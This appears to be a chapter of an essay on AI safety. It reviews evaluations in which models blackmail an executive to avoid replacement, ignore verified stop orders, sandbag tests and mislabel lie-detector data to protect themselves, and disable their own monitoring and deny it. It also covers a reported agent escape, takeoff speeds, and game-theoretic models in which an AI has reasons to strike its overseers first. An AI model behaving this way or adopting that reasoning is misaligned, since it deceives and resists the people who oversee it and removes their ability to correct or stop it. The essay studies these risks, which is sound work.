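In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a model working for a fictional company learns from emails that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models differed more in a scenario about leaking confidential documents. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them 4% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini models did so 99% or 100% of the time.

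These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic says, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that it deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that they preferred ethical ways when they had them. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use. In an even harsher scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

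A contrived test can still show that safety training has a gap, which was Anthropic's main conclusion. It is much harder to tell how far the test is from normal use. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action, so that researchers could compare their prompts with those businesses write. Without such a measure, a rate of 96% applies only to the one carefully built situation that was tested.

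The result most relevant to the survival claim came from a variant with no conflict over goals. The company's emails described the replacement model as having exactly the same priorities and performing better. By the previous section's reasoning about successors, an AI that cared only about its goal should have accepted replacement, but most models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that they could not verify the description of the new model, which would be a sensible worry for a goal-driven AI. Others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected that a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup all played a part, but could not tell how much each contributed.

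Newer models from the same companies behave very differently in this test. *From 8B to frontier* (2026) repeated it on 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, even when the prompt told them that nobody would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%, and an instruction not to endanger people lowered DeepSeek's rate only to 73%. So developers can largely remove the behaviour from a known scenario, although some of the improvement may come from models recognising a test that has been public for a year.

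*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to an earlier study led by Lynch, looks for failures in new scenarios. In one, a fictional AI lab decides to remove some of a model's capacity for introspection, over the objections of the AI agent that runs the lab's experiments. Keeping the first move includes being able to correct an AI as well as stop it, and this scenario tests whether an agent will let overseers make such a correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, but many blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that these counts do not rank the models fairly, because they searched for failures and tuned the scenario on particular models, including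 Gemini.

### Orders to stop during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used records of AI agents doing programming work instead of dramatic stories. They cut each record off, inserted a message ordering the agent to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its real operator. They tested each of seven recent models with six differently worded orders at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests.

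Non-compliance was rare, averaging 0.8% on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the second set. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, the rates on that set rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

An agent has good reason to be wary of an order it can't verify, because an attacker could have planted it. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding stop orders in files the agents read while working, again without a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 of these false orders, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution, which overseers can reduce by proving who they are.

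Doubt about whether the order was genuine does not explain all of the non-compliance. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the order was genuine. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, and it took this as a reason to finish the repair quickly. On the first set of benchmark tasks, agents gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant responses.

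Even a low rate of ignoring stop orders matters to an overseer who has to stop many agents at once. If 200 agents receive a stop order and each independently has a 1.4% chance of ignoring it, about three will probably carry on, and the chance that all 200 stop is only about 6%. However, the order is only a request, and the operator could still cut off the computing power of any agents that ignore it.

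### What the resistance protects

The best evidence on motive comes from experiments that keep the decision the same and change who stands to lose from it. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included several of these in a test of 15 models. In the test, a simulated person asks an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, give up computing power or report its own error. The agents showed what Zhang and colleagues call self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

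That is a broad use of the term, covering both an agent that protests and then complies and one that hands the decision back to the person who delegated it. Handing the decision back, which many employers would want an agent to do, accounted for 43% of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had one of the highest overall rates. Counting only the cases in which the person never got the outcome they wanted gives about 18% of all episodes.

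Some comparisons suggest that agents protect themselves. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when nothing depended on the score. In another comparison, agents labelling training examples for a lie detector mislabelled deceptive examples 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

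Other comparisons suggest that agents resist because of the effect on their work or on other people. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents were also at least as likely to resist a cost cut that removed an ordinary tool as one that removed them (64% against 51%). An experimenter who tested only the agent's own removal might have mistaken the 51% for evidence of a survival drive.

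Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the agent stood to lose. When it faced restriction rather than permanent deletion, it resisted and cited its own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%. It resisted and cited the task in 12% of episodes in both cases. Stated reasons can be false, but here behaviour changed as those reasons would predict. So there is fair evidence that some present models sometimes act to avoid their own removal. There is much less evidence for a general drive to survive, since the same models often act for a task or a user, and sometimes for another AI.

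Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into this last behaviour, which the researchers call peer preservation. They suggested that models might be imitating how humans protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either tendency could weaken a plan to use one AI to shut down another.

### Agents that switched off their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases from its internal coding work, where nobody was testing for resistance. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat. It later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent removed a program's safety monitor while moving the program to match an existing example, then falsely told the user that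 it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed them to weaken the protections.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents pushing too hard to complete their tasks. It had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

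Neither agent was facing shutdown, so these cases are weak evidence for a survival motive. The false denial is harder to explain as overeagerness to complete the task, although it could also have been a plain error. But whatever the agents' motives, overseers who lose their alerts take longer to detect a problem, and an instruction the agents could interpret too broadly was enough to cause that loss.

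### Could a model beat prepared overseers?

Most of these experiments made it easy for the model to interfere with shutdown. In Palisade's quiz, the shutdown mechanism was on a computer that the model could alter, and nobody was there to step in. A prepared overseer would keep the switch out of the model's reach. Palisade concluded in July 2025 that current models posed "no significant threat", partly because they did much worse than human experts on AI research tasks that took longer than about an hour. Developments since then make that judgement less reassuring.

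Overseers' weak point so far has been noticing misbehaviour. Before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, staff missed the agents' misbehaviour for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff then spotted an escape and cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the agents broke out again unnoticed, and staff shut them down only after the hack. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. It saw this mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade them, so the results don't show that the models are inclined to do so on their own.

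SurvAIval gives some idea of what preparation would involve. In 35% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues counted as self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step. An overseer who read only the conversation could have mistaken either for compliance. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, 82% of self-preservation cases blocked the outcome. When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent intervened, fewer than half did, although agents resisted slightly more often.

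The experiments with unguarded switches mainly show which models would try to resist shutdown, and that can change from one version to the next. None of these experiments tested a model against alert staff with a switch it could not reach, so they do not show whether a present model could defeat prepared overseers.

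## How much warning rising capability would give

Overseers survived every failure described so far, so they could study it and change something before the next model. Whether they can keep learning this way depends on how fast AI improves. If ten years separate a model that misbehaves clumsily from one that can defeat its overseers, developers have time to find out what went wrong and try another remedy if the first fails, but if the gap is a few weeks, even the first may not be ready in time.

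### Fast and slow takeoff

Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff unlikely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model of Bostrom's in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and would be infinite at 18 months. Most of the growth comes at the end, when overseers have the least time to respond.

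Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, proposed a different measure in 2018. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The economy now takes more than 20 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Bostrom would probably call it moderate, so people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may expect much the same thing.

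### The first critical try

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that gradual learning will fail at the step that matters most. Developers can safely test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat humans, but the methods must then work on the first AI strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try, and it is the same moment as Bostrom's "one chance". All earlier attempts will have been on a different kind of system.

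Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers are not learning much from the earlier attempts either. *Will there be warning shots?*, their online supplement to the book, compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component and traced the probable cause to a worn silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven later Apollo missions that attempted to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding out what caused it. If that is right, extra time helps overseers less than it seems to, because they can repeat an experiment many times without understanding the result.

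Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known claim on this subject is that "superintelligences don't give warning shots". A warning shot is a harmful but recoverable event that shows people a danger before it becomes irreversible, and an AI that could win would not leave its overseers a chance to recover. The claim is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't rule out warning shots from weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these may happen but doubt that people will draw the right conclusion. They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no truly alarming behaviour while AIs are still too weak to be a threat.

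### The case for gradual change

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff mainly because an AI that can do something remarkable normally has a predecessor that does it slightly worse. Many companies are looking for profitable improvements, so somebody will probably build and sell the predecessor. By the time an AI could overpower today's institutions, those institutions would have had years of experience with AIs nearly as strong, including some that failed in public. They would also have other AIs helping them with research, security and monitoring.

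On this view, the first AI strong enough to win has to beat a world better defended than today's. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think such defence could work well in computer security, because attack and defence would both move at the speed of AI. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They also don't think developers yet know how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems.

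The disagreement is about how closely the last AI that is too weak to win resembles the first one that is strong enough. If progress comes in small steps, the two will have similar abilities and probably similar flaws, so most methods that work on one should work on the other. This is a good answer to the worry that methods will fail on a much more capable system, but a weaker one to the worry that an AI is waiting until it can win. Even a small gain in ability can turn a strike that would fail into one that would succeed, and such an AI would change its behaviour at that point.

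### An illustration with four doublings

Suppose, for illustration, that four doublings of capability separate the first AI that visibly misbehaves from the first that can defeat its overseers. If each doubling takes six months, overseers have 24 months of warning. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they have 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 11.25 months.

If it takes six months to diagnose a failure and then build and test a remedy, overseers could do this four times at the steady pace but only once at the accelerating pace. They would also see fewer models at the accelerating pace. A developer that finishes a model every three months would produce seven at the steady pace before one that could win, and the seventh would be half a doubling short of the capability needed. At the accelerating pace it would produce three. The third, in month nine, would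 have a quarter of the capability needed, and the next could win.

If the world becomes better defended, as Christiano suggests, the AI would need more doublings to close the gap. For example, if defences improve by half a doubling for every doubling of the AI's capability, the AI needs eight doublings instead of four.

| Pace of the doublings | Time for four | Time for eight |
|---|---|---|
| Six months each | 24 months | 48 months |
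| Each half as long as the last | 11.25 months | just under 12 months |
| Each half as long as the last, but never under three months | 15 months | 27 months |

Better defences double the warning time if capability grows at a steady pace. But if each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, the same defences add only about three weeks, and the total warning time never exceeds 12 months, however many more doublings follow. The gradual argument therefore depends on the pace staying fairly steady, at least long enough for defenders to use what they learn.

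### Could progress accelerate that much?

The halving pattern comes from a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, which Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the model, AIs do the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so they finish the next one in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

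Nobody expects that to happen literally, and Ord gives a reason why growth would depart from the model early. Each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time, and growth can reach infinity on a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. That seems unlikely because, as Chan and colleagues note, a single training run can take three months or more. The last row of the table assumes that each generation takes at least three months and brings at most one doubling. If AIs made bigger jumps in each generation, overseers would have less time and fewer intermediate models to learn from.

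Diminishing returns would also slow progress. Economists summarise them in a number, *r*, roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AIs do all the research, better software also means a larger research workforce. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

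Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. In the simplest version of the model, where researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 89% as long for an *r* of 1.2 and 72% for 1.9. Overseers would then have about 20 months over the four doublings in the illustration if *r* is 1.2, and about 16 months if it is 1.9. The time would halve at every step only if research had no diminishing returns.

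These estimates are very uncertain, and they leave out other obstacles, such as researchers' need for computing power to run experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

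Thorstad thinks the idea of explosive growth lacks support. He points out that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies, for example, won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Ord replies to such claims that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

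Thorstad's third argument is about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up and one-tenth cannot, the whole can run at most ten times faster. This is a sound objection to infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would be more than enough to cause trouble. Ord makes the same point about AI research, where a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without any explosion. In the illustration, it would cut 24 months to 2.4, far less time than the accelerating path allows.

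Some forecasters expect a speed-up of about this size across technology as a whole. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if he is right, overseers could still run out of time, because they could lose the first move to an AI much less intelligent than that.

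### What measurements in 2026 show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a task an AI agent can reliably complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported in April that this length had doubled about every seven months for years, and more recently every three to four. Four doublings would take 28 months at the older pace and 12 to 16 at the newer one. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a visible failure from an AI that can win, so the pace alone does not give a deadline. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

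In November, OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 models, tested on text from its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

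The acceleration may compound if AIs are speeding up the research that improves them, but it may soon fade if OpenAI was catching up on a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commenter gw (2026) favours the backlog as the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The timing fits, since the break in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as the result of two years of research.

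Another commenter, nostalgebraist, gives a similar explanation for Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. The same improvement could have reached the two companies at different times. It came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training after pretraining in which models learn from rewards, so it cannot account for OpenAI's falling pretraining loss. But the two explanations are compatible, and together they could explain much of the recent acceleration without any self-improving AI.

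More direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research exists, but outsiders cannot inspect most of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and a significant risk of further acceleration, although it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. In July, METR (2026) reviewed staff estimates of how much AI increases their productivity. The estimates were around two and four times, and both original reports contain strong warnings about relying on them.

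Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. They cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Overseers should not expect such data to settle in advance whether an explosion will happen. Ord shows that growth measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule one out, because a process that looks tame now can speed up later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

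### Did the incidents of 2026 work as warning shots?

The clearest candidate for a warning shot is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) quoted Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, calling it "a clear warning shot". Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for mandatory independent safety testing. A week later, employees of the leading companies asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

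This reaction was much bigger than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted from earlier experience. In August 2025 they had described the response to previous warning signs as "more or less, a collective shrug".

Investigators also studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning instead of just waiting for OpenAI to retrain its models. Chan and colleagues cite an independent investigation that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published in August. The investigators worked quickly, but an account of what agents did and how they reasoned still falls short of identifying the specific cause.

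People disagreed about what to do next. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted open models without restrictions, because the leading commercial models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa argued that companies should enforce security with controls outside the model, whatever instructions the model has. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI's controls had simply failed.

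Some of these proposals are compatible, but Delangue's would spread the kind of model that Trager expected governments to restrict. Most of the proposals concern the next cyberattack. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted something like this, arguing that a disaster caused by a weaker AI would lead people to fix the problems of weaker AIs. Iyer's proposal is perhaps the most useful for keeping the first move, since it doesn't depend on the model's goals.

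How a government responds to a shock may depend more on what its officials were already prepared to do than on the size of the shock. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that research on making viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions after COVID-19, even though scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

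The response in 2026 was building before July. American officials became alarmed in April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and in June President Trump invited companies to voluntarily give the government early access to new models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation on its own but came on top of other "wake-up moments". This is roughly what the gradual view predicts. Several moderate warnings moved governments further than one had, but this took months, a delay that is tolerable only if AI progress is slow enough.

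### Slowing down to buy time

If warning time is too short, one remedy is to slow AI down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* described how a race to superintelligence could end badly, published *AI 2040*, a plan for a slowdown. *AI 2040* describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, with companies open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

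Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that researchers could probably solve alignment given enough time, but that they will not have that time on the current path.

Ten extra years would add ten years of warning only if they all came after AIs began to misbehave in informative ways. If they all came before, overseers would have more time to prepare but no more time to learn from failures. Delay is most valuable while AIs are strong enough to reveal serious problems but still too weak to win. The plan seems designed for this, since Thomas Larsen, another of its authors, described spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the illustration, stretching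 each doubling from six months to two years would lengthen the warning from two years to eight.

Semafor reports that supporters of faster progress reject the plan because they do not accept that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Some people who do take the danger seriously also object. Ideas can keep spreading while large projects wait, so more groups might be able to build a superintelligence by the end of a slowdown than at the start. And if companies stockpiled chips and research for years and the deal then collapsed, they could use them all at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had slowed down. A delay could still be useful, but its value depends on what people learn during it and how it ends.

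Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested pacing development by what overseers can do instead of by the calendar. As Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If the milestones were good, faster research would no longer shorten the warning time, because companies would have to wait for the overseers before the next doubling.

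Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal but says a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become considerably more capable without crossing a limit on loss alone. Each company would also need some assurance that its rivals were stopping at the same point.

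## Why neither side can promise to wait

Slower development gives overseers more time to prepare, but an AI can use the same time to prepare against them. The earlier calculation of when an AI would strike used a fixed risk of shutdown. But overseers decide when to shut an AI down partly by guessing what it will do, and a capable AI would be guessing what they will do too. So each side might prefer to leave the other alone and still have good reason to strike.

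### Why a deal normally beats a fight

Most conflicts end without violence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks whether that is reassuring when one side is an AI with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He starts from a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Two sides are dividing a stock of resources, and they can either agree on a split or go to war. A war always destroys some of the resources, and the winner takes the rest.

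Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total to each side. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4, such as 50–50 or 45–55. If one side had only a 30% chance, war would be worth 0.24 to it and 0.56 to its opponent. Both would still prefer some deals to war, but the weaker side would have to accept a smaller share, between 0.24 and 0.44. The range of deals that both prefer to war is always as wide as the share that war would destroy.

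Wars happen anyway, partly because the two sides disagree about who would win. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 56% of the original resources, and no split can give both of them that much. With that level of destruction, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 125%.

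Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree more about who would win a conflict than human enemies usually do. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and both sides may gain by bluffing. People may also be so used to AI as an obedient tool that they assume they would win. Overseers certain of winning would value a fight at 0.8, so they would refuse any deal with an AI that thought its chances were even and insisted on at least 0.4.

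### How growing power breaks the deal

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war can still fail to reach a deal if they expect those odds to change. Goldstein explains this with two rounds of bargaining, in which whoever wins a war in the first round also gets the resources in the second.

Suppose the overseers have a 90% chance of winning a war today but expect only a 10% chance in the second round, and a war today would destroy 20% of the resources in both rounds. Fighting now is worth a total of 1.44 to the overseers (0.72 per round) and 0.16 to the AI. A lasting agreement that gave the overseers three-quarters of the resources in each round would be better for both sides, since the overseers would get a total of 1.5 and the AI 0.5.

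The AI has no way to make such an agreement last. In the second round it could expect 0.72 from a fight, so it would have no reason to accept the 0.25 it had agreed to, and the overseers would be left with at most 0.28. Even if the AI let them have everything in the first round, they would get at most 1.28 in total, less than the 1.44 they can expect from fighting today. They therefore do better with a preventive strike, an attack made now because they expect the other side to be stronger later. An AI that can follow this reasoning should expect the strike. If attacking first would improve its poor odds, it has a reason to do so, although it too would have preferred the agreement.

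The risk that a state will attack a rising rival before it grows stronger is often called the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens made war inevitable. Some scholars think the First World War broke out because Germany wanted to stop Russia from growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein thinks AI could be harder to bargain with than any rising state has been, because its abilities might grow much faster and in sudden jumps.

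A smaller jump in the AI's power could make peace possible. If the overseers' chance of winning fell from 90% to 60% instead of 10%, they could count on at least 0.48 in the second round, because a fight would then be worth that much to them. The AI could avoid a fight by letting them have everything in the first round, for a total of 1.48. Fearon argued in later work that rational parties may be able to keep striking new bargains while power shifts gradually.

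Rendall and colleagues argue that humans and AI face a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. They argue that people could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent. Overseers would fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI would expect to be shut down, so both might have an incentive to strike first "even if both preferred to cooperate".

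The dilemma arises only if overseers believe that the AI will overtake them. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war with another state over AI. Overseers who share that disbelief would also be less likely to shut an AI down preventively. The AI would then have less reason to hurry, but the overseers would be unprepared if it turned out to be dangerous.

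### Bargaining over the off switch

An off switch is especially hard to bargain over because whoever controls it is stronger in every later dispute. Goldstein says that if humans persuade an AI to accept one, the AI has agreed to become less powerful. He compares this with fighting over the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground gives an army an advantage in the next battle.

Suppose an AI and its overseers have equal chances in a fight, so the AI can count on at least 0.4 of the resources. The overseers offer it 0.5 if it accepts a switch that would raise their own chance of winning to 90%. Once the switch is in place, however, a fight is worth only 0.08 to the AI, so the overseers could cut its share to little more than that. A bigger offer would not help, because the overseers could go back on that too. Goldstein finds the same problem when an AI asks for permission to improve itself,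 since even limited permission would give it somewhat more power in the next negotiation.

The argument matters only if an AI becomes strong enough to negotiate, because overseers don't need anyone's consent to use the off switches they already have.

Limited action may not help much either. Human enemies often limit a war by not crossing an obvious line, such as a river, a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, calls these lines focal points and says they work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres may be in human cities. If overseers halved an AI's computing power and meant to go no further, they might have no convincing way to show that they would stop there.

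### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein model the conflict as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each player either attacks the other or leaves it alone.

They define an attack broadly. A human attack is anything that stops an AI from pursuing its goals, so it includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, which developers would regard as maintenance. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides would try to make the result permanent, because a half-beaten opponent could recover and retaliate. The payoffs are:

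| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000 each | Humans 5000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI 5000 | 3000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5000 instead of 3000 if it holds back. So both sides attack and get 1000 each, although they would each have got 3000 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

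The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that every attack destroys some, that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and that two attacks destroy more than one does. They think present law pushes humans towards attacking. An AI is its developer's property. The developer loses money whenever the AI pursues its own goals, and would rather run a better-aligned replacement. Courts and police would support the developer's right to delete the AI. The developer gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

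Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, which makes it a good test for a remedy. Their choice isn't evidence that humans and AIs would actually be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When holding back is also stable

The outcome changes if a lone attacker gets only 2000 and everything else stays the same:

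| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000 each | Humans 2000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI 2000 | 3000 each |

Each side still does best to attack if the other attacks, but it now does best to hold back if the other holds back, because holding back then yields 3000 and attacking yields 2000. This is an assurance game, in which neither side has a reason to attack if both expect peace.

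Peace still requires some trust. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If a lone attacker got 2900, that threshold would fall to about 9%, so a small suspicion could start a fight that neither side wanted.

Which game is closer to reality depends on whether a surprise attack would leave the attacker better off than continued peace. For an AI, that depends on how likely the attack is to succeed, how much of what it wants would survive, whether it could run power stations and chip factories without people, and what it gets from peace. If its overseers never let it pursue any goal of its own, even a risky attack may look attractive. For humans, it depends on how much they rely on the AI and how easily they could replace it.

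The two sides may have different incentives. Suppose an AI that still needs human workers would get only 2000 from attacking alone, but its developer would get 5000 by replacing it. The developer does better by attacking, whatever the AI does. The AI can foresee this, so it attacks too, since it would get 1000 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Developers already retire models routinely, so this mixed case may be the most realistic of the three. In this case, making the AI dependent on people would not be enough to prevent conflict.

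A secure first move would remove one of the overseers' two reasons to attack. In the table, humans who hold back get nothing if the AI attacks. If they could reliably detect and stop the attack in time, they would lose much less and wouldn't need to shut down an AI merely out of fear, though they might still do it for the gain.

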